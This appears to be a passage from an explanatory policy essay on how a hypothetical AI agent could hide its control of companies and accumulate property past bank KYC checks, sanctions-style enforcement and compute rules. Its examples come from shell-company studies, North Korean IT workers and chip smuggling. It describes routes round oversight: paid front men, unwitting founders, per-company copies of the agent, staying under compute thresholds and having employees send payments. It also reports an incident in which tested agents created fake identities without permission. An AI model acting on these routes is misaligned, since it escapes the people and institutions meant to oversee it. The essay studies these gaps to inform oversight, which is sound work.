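Now that FinCEN has exempted American companies from its register, a company's bank is often the first institution to ask for proof of who owns it. An AI has no passport, but it may still pass the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because the bank checks the people an applicant presents, and the logistics agent can present its founders.

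### What a bank checks

Suppose the agent wants a new company to buy the substation, and one of the founders applies for the company's bank account. The bank tries to establish that the founder's passport is real and belongs to them. It also tries to find out who owns the company and what the account is for. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) lists what the bank needs under FATF's rules: proof that the company exists, its bylaws, its registered address, and either a verified copy of the owner's photo identification or a visit from the owner in person.

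| Question | The founders' company | A company with a paid stranger posing as owner |
|---|---|---|
| Is the passport real? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it belong to the applicant? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the named person own the company? | Yes | No, but the documents say so |
| What is the account for? | Buying property, which is true | Buying property, which is true |
| Who will make the decisions? | The agent, but the bank records a founder | The agent, but the bank records the stranger |

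American banks ask a company to name one person with significant responsibility for managing it. A founder who is its president can truthfully give his own name, even if he approves whatever an AI agent proposes.

Findley and colleagues point out that a bank has to verify both who a person is and that this person really owns the company, rather than standing in for someone else. A passport verifies only the person's identity. For ownership, American banks may generally rely on what the customer tells them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

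The check also covers the company only as it is on the day it opens the account. If the founders ran the company themselves for two years and then handed it to the agent, everything in the bank's file could still be correct.

### Companies for sale

An AI without founders could try to buy a company from a corporate service provider, a firm that sets up companies for clients. Under FATF's standards, these firms should check identities too, and the political scientist Jason Sharman has repeatedly tested whether they do. For *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), he approached 54 providers in 22 countries, and 17 were willing to set up a company without seeing any identification.

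Sharman then ran a much larger test with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson. They invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails in their names to about 3,770 providers in some 180 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and what identification the provider needed. Proper identification meant a certified copy of a photo document. Almost half of the replies failed to ask for it, and 22% asked for no identification at all, according to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Roughly half of the replies that fell short asked for an uncertified copy, which is a smaller lapse.

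Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare these results with a repeat of the test a decade later:

| Response to a request | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified photo identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified photo identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

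If 10% of requests lead to an offer of a company without identification, a buyer needs on average

$$\frac{1}{0.10}=10$$

requests to get one. In the first test the average was about 11. The difference is too small to show that providers got worse, and the two tests didn't cover the same group of firms. But many governments had passed new laws on company ownership in between, and the results show no sign of an improvement.

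The same calculation shows how a rule can fail even if most firms obey it. If enforcement cut the share of lax responses from 10% to 1%, a buyer would need 100 requests. That would discourage many people, but an AI can write 100 emails in minutes. Providers could make this harder by reporting suspicious requests to a shared database, so that dozens of refusals would leave a record.

Enforcement seems to make some difference. A buyer would have needed more than 25 requests in offshore financial centers, which had faced years of pressure to tighten their rules, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American providers rarely answered the invented consultants, but 274 of their 660 replies asked for no identification. Across the jurisdictions the researchers compared, however, the strictness of the law explained only 17% of the variation in how well providers complied.

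Providers also paid limited attention to who was asking. Outside the United States, 8.7% of requests from harmless-looking customers led to an offer that required no identification, compared with 5.4% from customers with apparent links to terrorism and 8.9% from customers who worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country.

These providers had only offered by email to form a company, and some might have asked for a passport before doing so. The company would also need a bank account to pay $20 million for a substation.

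### Banks ask everyone the same questions

The three researchers then tested banks. They set up real companies, some of which looked like high risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and emailed 15,563 requests for accounts to internationally connected banks around the world. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that a company's apparent risk had little effect on whether banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The amount of money on offer made no difference either, so greed doesn't explain the result. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

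A bank that asks every company for its owner's passport will still turn away a company that can't produce one. But a bank would probably notice an AI behind a company only if an employee found something odd and kept asking. FATF wants banks to look harder at customers who seem risky, but in 2019 its own executive secretary, David Lewis, complained that the checks too often become "a tick-box process". If so, they would be unlikely to catch an AI-run company with the right documents.

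### How AI agents do on identity checks

Researchers have tested AI agents on identity checks mainly to learn whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. To do that, it would have to pay for computers. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that agents could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

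According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests cover several skills in simplified settings, so 60% isn't the pass rate for identity checks. AISI had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in *RepliBench*, so its finding about KYC may no longer hold.

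More recent evidence came by accident from a routine AISI test of AI agents' hacking skills. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that the agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, including creating fake identities and targeting real software developers. There was no known real-world harm.

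The incident shows that agents sometimes invent people without permission, but not that these agents could open a bank account, since passing a bank's identity checks is much harder than inventing a person online. An AI that invents people might lie to a bank even if all its deals were fair, which would put it in the falsified case.

At a conference in June, two industry leaders said that banks hadn't built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

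### A person who lends a name

An AI's ability to pass an identity check by itself may matter less than its ability to find a human to take it. A person with a genuine passport can pass the first check, answer the phone when the bank calls and visit a branch if the bank insists. An AI using an invented identity would have to get past each of these steps separately.

Many people will lend their names. The Singaporean bank OCBC alone finds more than 200 money mules a month, and some of the North Koreans who work remotely for American companies use other people's identities. If a stranger charged $20,000 a year to pose as the owner of the company that buys the substation, each year's fee would be 0.1% of the purchase price. So even if banks could detect every AI applicant, the AI's costs would hardly rise.

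Someone who knowingly acts for an AI can still betray it or demand more money. LoPucki notes that algorithms, which have no bodies, are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. Requiring a human gives courts someone to fine, which is a good reason to keep the requirement even if it wouldn't stop an AI with money.

Someone who unknowingly lends an AI their name is much less of a risk to it than someone who knows. The founders have nothing to confess and would probably defend the agent if anyone accused it. A manager hired by email who thought the employer was human might be nearly as convincing.

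### Know your agent

In 2026 payment companies began to check agents as well as customers, an approach they call "know your agent". Zhuoqun Bian is the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments company Ant Group. She thinks banks should ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

On September 6, Ant International, Ant Group's global payments business, announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a common framework for recognizing trusted agents. Five days later, Ant Group launched APASS, which gives each agent an identity and assesses risk from its behavior, according to the Chinese news report *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (财经网, 2026).

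Ant International has also introduced business accounts for AI agents. Ant verifies which agent is using an account and watches its transactions as they happen, and the business can intervene, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant covers all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction.

If the logistics agent paid for the substation from such an account, Ant would know that software had made the payment, which ordinary KYC checks wouldn't reveal. Bian's other questions would establish that the agent belongs to the logistics company and that the founders authorized it. Both answers would be true, but they wouldn't reveal the agent's goal. The founders could step in, but they have been able to do that for eight years. The guarantee wouldn't help them either, because nobody tricked the agent and it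 didn't misread anything.

If several companies bought the farmland, the substation and the data center through different banks, and every bank recorded the same identity for the agent behind them, an investigator could connect the purchases. A single bank can't do this, and it is no longer possible with FinCEN's register. But the agent could run a separate copy of itself for each company. If each copy had its own identity, an investigator could connect the purchases only if the records also named the person responsible for all the copies.

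If a stranger posed as the owner, the scheme would tie the agent to that stranger, so it would be no more reliable than the KYC check on the stranger. The agent also needs a reason to register. An agent that wanted to stay out of the records could prepare each payment and have an employee send it.

### Banks that keep agents out

Major American banks have been blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Some customers had given agents their passwords, which makes it hard for a bank to call the resulting payments unauthorized. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said letting in just any outside agent would be too risky. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily report on how many times the firm has blocked agents, and says the number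 is small.

If the logistics company's bank had this policy, the agent couldn't send the $20 million itself. A founder or bookkeeper would have to log in and approve the payment, which would give them a chance to ask why a freight company needs a substation. But the founders stopped asking such questions long ago, and the bookkeeper would be paying for something the company had already agreed to buy.

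The bank would then see an ordinary customer making an ordinary payment. Blocking agent logins may protect customers from an agent that empties their accounts, but it can also hide an AI's role from the bank. An account registered to the agent would record that role. The bank would at least learn from a blocked login that the company uses an agent, and a bank employee could ask the founders what the agent is allowed to do.

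### Who rents computers to an AI?

An AI also has to get computing capacity from someone. Cloud providers usually ask customers for little more than contact details and a way to pay, far less than a bank asks for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes requiring cloud providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

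In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers and a 2023 order about AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the department issued no final rule that year.

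Requiring a KYC check before each computer rental would matter most for an AI with no human helping it. *RepliBench* found that agents were better at renting computers than at passing KYC checks, so the requirement would make the rental harder for them. But an AI could get past this check too by paying a stranger to complete it.

The logistics agent would hardly notice the proposed rule, because its company is American and its founders could prove it. A rule that covered all customers but only very large amounts of computing would probably miss it as well. Suppose the agent runs on a server with eight chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the server performs

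$$8\times(4\times10^{14})\times(3.15\times10^{7})\approx10^{23}$$

operations. The 2023 order required developers to report the training of models that used more than 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. A threshold that high can catch a company training a new model, but not an agent that only needs to keep running. The agent could run hundreds of copies on rented servers and still stay below it. A much lower threshold would cover a great many ordinary businesses.

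By the eighth year, the agent owns a data center and rents part of it to other firms. A KYC duty on cloud providers might then require the agent's company to check its customers' identities. Nobody would have to check the agent unless the firms that sold it chips had a similar duty.

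## What does sanctions evasion show about finding hidden controllers?

Governments put a lot of effort into finding people who hide behind other people's companies. Sanctions forbid dealing with particular people, companies or countries, so anyone under sanctions who still wants to trade has to do it under another name. The other party often gets exactly what it agreed to, as the sellers in the running example do. Sanctions evasion can therefore show how long a hidden controller can keep trading while experienced investigators look for it.

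### How governments enforce sanctions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people, companies and ships that Americans may not do business with. Banks must freeze any property of those listed that comes under US jurisdiction. For example, a notice from OFAC (2018) blocks the property of Volasys Silver Star, a company in Vladivostok, for exporting North Korean workers. Banks automatically screen customers and payments against the list, and many large companies screen their buyers.

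Export controls apply to goods. A company may need a license from the Commerce Department to sell certain products abroad, including the most advanced AI chips, depending on the country and the buyer.

In CyberScoop's *What to do if your company discovers a North Korean worker in its ranks*, former OFAC lawyer Caroline Brown explains that an employer can be liable under sanctions law for paying a North Korean even if it didn't know who the worker was. Reporting itself can halve the employer's penalty. Employers and banks therefore have a reason to check whom they are paying, even if the work is good. The family that sold its farm to the logistics agent had no such reason to check who was buying it.

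OFAC also blocks any company in which listed people own at least 50%, even if the company isn't on the list. Suppose Maria, who owned 60% of Alder in the earlier chain of companies, is on the list. Alder is then blocked, and so are Birch and Cedar, because a blocked company owns 60% of each. But if Maria owned nothing and only gave the orders, the American rule wouldn't cover the companies until OFAC listed them by name. The European Union's rules also cover companies that a listed person controls. If the United States put an AI on its list, the ownership rule wouldn't cover the companies it controlled, because the AI owns no shares.

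### Programmers from North Korea

North Korea has sent thousands of programmers abroad, many of them to China and Russia, to get remote jobs with Western companies under false identities. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* reports that the workers have been active since at least 2017 and were earning an estimated $350 million to $800 million a year by 2024. The state takes 85–90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

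Many employers were happy with the work. When told that an employee was probably North Korean, one employer replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy," according to a Google executive quoted in Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had met had hired one by mistake. All nine work in an industry that sells protection against such hires, but employers' reluctance to talk suggests that the public cases are only a small part of the total.

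This is the closest human parallel to an AI that earns money through honest work while hiding who it works for. It belongs with the falsified case because the workers lie about their identities, often using stolen ones. Some have also stolen source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid, which counts as seizure. But investigators who have dealt with them say most just want to stay employed.

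In September 2018 the Treasury sanctioned two companies behind one such group, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silver Star in Russia. FDD's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese and Russian IT Companies Funding North Korea* (2018) explains that Yanbian Silverstar was Chinese in name only and run by North Koreans. In December 2024 a grand jury indicted 14 North Koreans who had allegedly worked for the two companies. According to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, the companies had at least 130 IT workers, and the scheme brought in at least $88 million over about six years. That is about $113,000 per worker per year, close to the $10,000 a month that some of them had orders to earn.

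The scheme ended in March 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Court indicts 14 North Korean IT workers tied to $88 million in illicit gains*, four and a half years after the Treasury had named both companies. The sanctions did little because employers never saw the companies' names. Each thought it was paying an individual programmer, whose name wasn't on any sanctions list. By the time the Justice Department announced the indictment in December 2024, it had seized about $2.3 million from the group, or 2.6% of the $88 million. That share is similar to Europol's estimates for criminal money in general.

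### What gave the programmers away

The evidence was often a small detail that didn't fit. Some fake company websites included an English translation of the Latin passage that designers use as filler. Several forged identity documents had the same tablecloth in the background. Some applicants wanted their laptops sent to a different address from the one on their ID. The security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker who had passed a background check and four video interviews. It discovered him in July 2024 because the laptop it had just sent him began loading malware.

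An employer's personnel department might notice a recycled résumé while its security team noticed an odd connection, but neither would raise the alarm unless they talked to each other. The FBI warns employers that no single sign reliably identifies these workers, and that strict checks have an unusually high risk of harming honest remote employees. This is the false-alarm problem from the example with 10 million companies, even though investigators here have hundreds of confirmed examples to learn from.

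The workers also need Americans to receive their laptops and keep them switched on at home, an arrangement investigators call a laptop farm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a group that placed workers at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024 and earned North Korea more than $5 million. Two New Jersey men helped the group by setting up shell companies that had bank accounts but no employees or operations. In April 2026 a judge sentenced them to 108 and 92 months in prison.

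Six American helpers received nearly $700,000 between them, or very roughly $30,000 each per year. An earlier example assumed that a stranger would charge $20,000 a year to pose as a company's owner, which was a bit low. The helpers' pay was about 14% of the scheme's earnings because a programmer's salary is small. If an AI paid the same fee to hide its purchase of a $20 million substation, the fee would be a tiny fraction of the price.

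The Justice Department (2026) announced the latest large case on October 13, when it said it had charged 14 people and searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the two Americans arrested had allegedly helped a group earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies since 2019. The scheme depended on deceiving these employers, and it allegedly lasted about seven years.

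The raids have changed how these groups work. The FBI has observed that the North Koreans now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in any one raid. The counts from raids are consistent with this, though they cover different groups and slightly different equipment. Investigators found more than 70 devices at eight locations in October 2024, about nine at each. In 2025 they took 137 laptops from 21 places, between six and seven at each, and in Texas they found fewer than five devices per home. CSIS similarly finds that new methods have repeatedly appeared right after new sanctions.

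### Tankers carrying Russian oil

Many of the deals that moved Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine were lawful where they took place. From December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia let their companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. India and China didn't join, so an Indian refiner that paid more broke no Indian law. But for those sales Russia needed ships and insurers that the rule didn't cover. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in 2024 that Russia had spent about $10 billion on a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers.

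The companies that owned and managed these ships could appear or grow quickly. Gatik Ship Management, in Mumbai, had two chemical tankers in 2021 and about 58 ships, worth roughly $1.6 billion, by the spring of 2023. Reporters traced it to an address in a shopping mall but couldn't establish who had paid for the fleet. After Western insurers and certifiers dropped Gatik's ships, nearly all the ships moved to other managers within months. New oil traders also appeared quickly. Nord Axis was registered in Hong Kong nine days before the invasion, and that summer it bought a stake in a huge Siberian oil project from the trading firm Trafigura.

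A ship is harder to replace than a company. Every large merchant ship has a seven-digit number that stays with its hull until it is scrapped, even if its name, flag or owner changes. Tankers must also broadcast their positions, and analysts can compare these signals with satellite images to find ships broadcasting false positions. In April 2025 Estonia detained a tanker called the *Kiwala* because it had no valid flag. When French forces boarded the same ship that September, it was called the *Boracay* but still had the same number.

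Governments increasingly listed the ships themselves. The United States listed 183 vessels on a single day in January 2025, and the European Union had listed 557 by October. Earlier, most of the roughly 40 tankers that the United States had listed by early 2024 stopped carrying Russian oil for months, because ports and buyers feared losing access to dollars. EU and British listings seem to have had less effect, since buyers in Asia had less to fear from them. Russia kept exporting millions of barrels a day despite the listings.

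Investigators could track a substation more easily than a tanker, because a substation can't move or change its name. But locating an asset doesn't necessarily reveal who controls it. In Gatik's case, anyone could look up the positions of its 58 ships, but the public still didn't learn whose money had bought them.

### AI chips that reached China

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company in another country can get around the rules by buying the chips and sending them on. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows that the scale of the smuggling was still poorly known two years after the controls began.

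A payment record helped investigators expose one network. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and investigators traced more than $50 million of the money to China. The day the pleas were announced, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Whether such a sale is a crime depends on the rules at the time, even if the chip, the price and the buyer's purpose are the same.

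In a larger case in March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone. If that is true, even a visit to the data center wasn't enough to reveal the diversion.

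In another case, the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei in October 2024 and found a component made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made a matching component for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. American officials later told researchers that TSMC had made more than two million of these components. TSMC had received its normal price for each one, so it would not have been able to identify the real customer from the payments.

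### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, is the most prominent current case. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes its history, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a new Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

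At that time Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it obtained a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, then billions of dollars in financing, and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

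Investigators have not yet established whether Chinese owners controlled Megaspeed or whether the company sent chips to China. McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the case points to at least a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia. In Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

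Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said publicly that there was no evidence of any diversion. Huang explained that the supply chain is very complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire considers Huang's answers evasive.

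Nvidia has some reason not to investigate a good customer too closely, but it also has strong reasons to avoid a scandal, and it knows its industry better than any bank does. If it couldn't tell who was behind a company that went from having almost no money to buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, a farmer or a utility would have little chance of finding out who controls the logistics agent's companies.

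Some Chinese developers didn't need to buy or smuggle chips. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Tim Scott's opening statement mentioned reports that they were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. American rules had largely allowed this for years, even though it gave developers what the controls were supposed to deny them, so the government could stop it only by changing the rules. On November 16, 2026, it prohibited China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy, and began to require licenses for exports to those three countries as well as Indonesia and Brazil.

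### The World Bank's corruption cases

*The Puppet Masters*, the 2011 study that LoPucki cites on front men, covers a wider range of hidden controllers. It examines 150 cases from 1980 onward in which senior officials used companies or similar arrangements to hide the proceeds of corruption, which totaled about $56.4 billion. Companies appeared in 128 cases, and trusts, foundations and other arrangements were less common. Nearly half the cases involved more than $20 million.

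Researchers for the World Bank (2011) also examined company registers in 40 jurisdictions and drew on the experience of more than 77 experts from 33 jurisdictions. Some of the researchers posed as customers who wanted to buy a company. Sharman, who co-wrote the study, later used this method on a much larger scale.

In the vast majority of cases studied by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (2021), a World Bank and United Nations partnership, the stolen money had passed through a bank account. When the researchers could identify who had set up or managed a company, it was usually a professional, such as a lawyer or a company service provider. Banks and these professionals therefore often hold better evidence than a public register, which may list only a front man. The study also recommends more training and staff for investigators.

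One section of the full report, published by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative, covers developing a "nose" for inappropriate complexity. A chain of companies in five countries, for example, is suspicious if it has no business purpose. This would help find an AI that hid behind an elaborate structure. But the logistics agent's companies all belong to the founders, so their ownership is too simple to raise this suspicion.

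The observation that front men usually confess fits the recent sanctions cases well. The owner of Hao Global pleaded guilty, as did both New Jersey men. One of them had traveled to China and met a former classmate he knew was North Korean, so he could identify someone, unlike a front man hired by email. But a confession helps only if the police can reach the people named in it, and eight others charged in the New Jersey men's case are still at large.

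All 150 cases were discovered, so they show how officials hid money and how investigators found it, but not how many officials got away with it. The researchers also started with an official suspected of a crime and then looked for the companies. In the undisclosed case, investigators would have to start with ordinary companies and no suspect.

### Why an AI could be harder to find

Someone who evades sanctions has to lie repeatedly, and any lie can go wrong. If each false job application had a 1% chance of exposing a group of North Korean workers, 100 independent applications would expose it with a probability of

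$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$$

An AI in the falsified case would face a similar risk, though it might need to make only one false statement to a bank, while the North Koreans need to make many. In the open and undisclosed cases, it wouldn't have to lie at all, so there would be no forged passports or dummy servers for an investigator to find.

The authorities would also have less power to act on what they found than they do in sanctions cases. If OFAC learns that a company on its sanctions list owns a substation, it can block the substation the same day, and the bank that handled the purchase may have to pay a penalty. But if a reporter proved that an AI had chosen all of the logistics company's purchases, the founders could reply that they had authorized this. They would still own everything, and no agency would have a clear reason to take any of it.

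Sanctions enforcers know whom they are looking for, whereas nobody has a list of misaligned AIs. Intelligence agencies have studied North Korea's government for decades and know where it is and who its officials are. Even with these advantages, the authorities needed years to stop the Silverstar scheme. A tenth of that ability to find hidden controllers would not be much use against an AI that broke no law.

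### Why an AI could be easier to stop

The evaders could usually replace whatever they lost. Suppose a hidden buyer operates for *L* months before the authorities shut it down, and then needs *R* months to start again. The share of the time that it is in business is

$$\frac{L}{L+R}$$

A North Korean worker who keeps a job for 24 months and finds another in one month is working 96% of the time. If an AI kept a substation and data center for 24 months before they were confiscated, and needed 36 months to replace them, it would have them 40% of the time. Land near transmission lines is scarce, a grid connection can take years, and only a few companies make the best AI chips. Enforcers can therefore do more damage to an AI that needs infrastructure than to a group that needs laptops.

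These assets are also hard to hide in large numbers. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so the 140,000 chips in the middle estimate of smuggling would need at least

$$\frac{140{,}000}{8}\times10\text{ kW}=175{,}000\text{ kW}$$

or 175 megawatts, even before cooling. No utility could overlook that much new demand at one site. But spread over 100 sites, it would be less than 2 megawatts each, which is ordinary for a factory. A single server, enough to run the logistics agent in the earlier example, draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Power use can reveal an AI that is expanding fast, but not one that is only staying alive.

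The calculation of time in business also assumes that the authorities confiscate what they find. They can do this to a sanctions evader, but they would need a new law or a court order to do it to a lawful buyer. Without either, the logistics agent would keep its substation 100% of the time, however easy it was to find.

An AI does have a serious disadvantage, because no country is obliged to protect it. The hidden controllers in these cases all had governments behind them or lived where American police couldn't arrest them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel ended in April 2024. Eleven countries set up a replacement that October, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), but it doesn't have the UN's authority. Russia also sent a fighter jet when Estonia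 tried to inspect a tanker in May 2025.

Further punishment has little effect on North Korea, and it stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the State Department, well over twice the highest estimate of its IT workers' annual earnings. This fits Thompson's model, in which an AI trades when it fears punishment and steals when it doesn't. The logistics agent has more reason to stay honest because a court could take its land in Ohio or California.

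An AI might find a protector, however. Its founders would probably defend it, as would a county that depended on it for electricity. It could also look for a friendly government abroad. Countries already compete to register companies and ships, and many want data centers. A small country with cheap power might welcome an investor that reliably paid its taxes. If the AI had broken no law, other countries could not cite a crime when they asked the host country to cooperate.

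## What other rules could reveal or limit lawful accumulation?

Some laws limit what people and companies may own even if nobody has committed a crime, and others require buyers to get permission first. The effect of such a rule on the logistics agent depends on whether the rule works in the open, undisclosed and falsified cases, and whether the agent could avoid it by moving to another country. The cost to ordinary businesses also matters, since nearly everyone subject to the rule will be a human with a normal reason to buy land.

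### Owners that never die

In medieval England, a lord made much of his money from the deaths of his tenants. An heir had to pay to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord could often keep the land's profits until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave it land lost these payments for good. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". If an AI controlled a company, that control would never pass to an heir either.

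In 1279 King Edward I banned anyone from buying, selling or giving away land in a way that put it in mortmain. According to the Internet History Sourcebooks Project's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, he complained that the realm was losing services meant for its defense. If someone broke the ban, the lord directly above them had a year to take the land. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months to take it, and if every lord failed to act, the king took it.

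The people most likely to notice a forbidden transfer could therefore gain a lot by acting on it. The logistics agent's neighbors, by contrast, would gain nothing by finding out who controls its companies. A modern government could offer them a share of any fine, as American regulators do for people who report securities fraud.

From 1280 the king made exceptions to the ban by granting licenses to give land to the Church. *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) warns that the license records support only rudimentary statistics, so it is hard to tell how much land the ban kept out of the Church's hands.

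Religious houses also kept finding ways around the law. Before 1279, some took thousand-year leases instead of buying land. Afterward they sued landowners who had secretly agreed to lose, until Parliament restricted this in 1285. Landowners then began to transfer land to friends, whom we would now call nominees, who held the title while a monastery collected the rent. *Mortmain*, an early encyclopedia article, explains that courts directed by the clergy made these friends hand over the income.

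Parliament responded in 1391, but this was 112 years after the original ban. According to the Ames Foundation's *The Age of Equity*, anyone who held land for the use of a religious house had to get a license or sell the land by Michaelmas, or forfeit it. The rule also covered land held for guilds and towns. Holding land in someone else's name no longer avoided the ban, because officials could look at who received the profits.

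A rule like this works in the open case, and nobody can avoid it by moving, because the land stays where it is. In the undisclosed case, however, a search for whoever benefits from the logistics company's profits would lead to the founders, who receive the dividend. A version for AI would have to identify who makes the decisions. It would also have to target something narrower than owners that never die, since that describes every company.

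A government could instead tax such owners as if they did die. Britain did something like this from 1885 to 1959, when it charged many corporate bodies a yearly duty because their property escaped the taxes that people's estates paid. Suppose a company with no human owners had to pay 40% of its wealth every 30 years. The average cost per year would be

$$1-0.6^{1/30}\approx1.7\%$$

In an earlier example, an AI that earned 7% a year and spent nothing took 77 years to go from owning a tenth of all wealth to owning half. With this tax, it would take about 190 years. But the logistics company would owe nothing, because it has human owners who will die.

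### Limits on reinvestment

Peter Thellusson, a London banker who died in 1797, left about £600,000 in a trust that none of his living descendants could draw on. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until the last of nine sons and grandsons had died, after which the fortune would go to the eldest male descendants of his three sons.

At 5% a year for 70 years, £600,000 grows to about £18 million. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) reports contemporary forecasts of £19 million to £38 million. Some people feared that such private fortunes might threaten the power of the Crown, according to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009). In 1800 Parliament limited how long a trust could reinvest its income, usually to 21 years after the giver's death or until an heir grew up.

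The new law didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ended in 1856. Three years later the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, less than at the start. His family had fought the will in court for years, and the Court of Chancery, which supervised the trust, was slow and expensive. In 1831 the Lord Chancellor said the estate's yearly income had risen only from about £20,000 to £22,000 in 33 years.

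Sitkoff concludes that the fear was misplaced, because a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if it outperforms all other investments. That claim is too strong, because a trust that spends nothing can gain on everyone else with only average returns, like the AI in the 7% example. Thellusson's trust failed because of its costs and poor returns, and an AI that managed its own property might have neither problem.

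Governments have since abandoned many of these limits. England ended its rule for most new trusts in 2009. Jersey, Guernsey and Manitoba also dropped their limits on how long trusts can last, and by 2005 twenty US states had abolished a related rule to attract trust business. Sitkoff and a colleague estimated that about $100 billion had moved to those states by 2003, and an AI could move its money just as easily.

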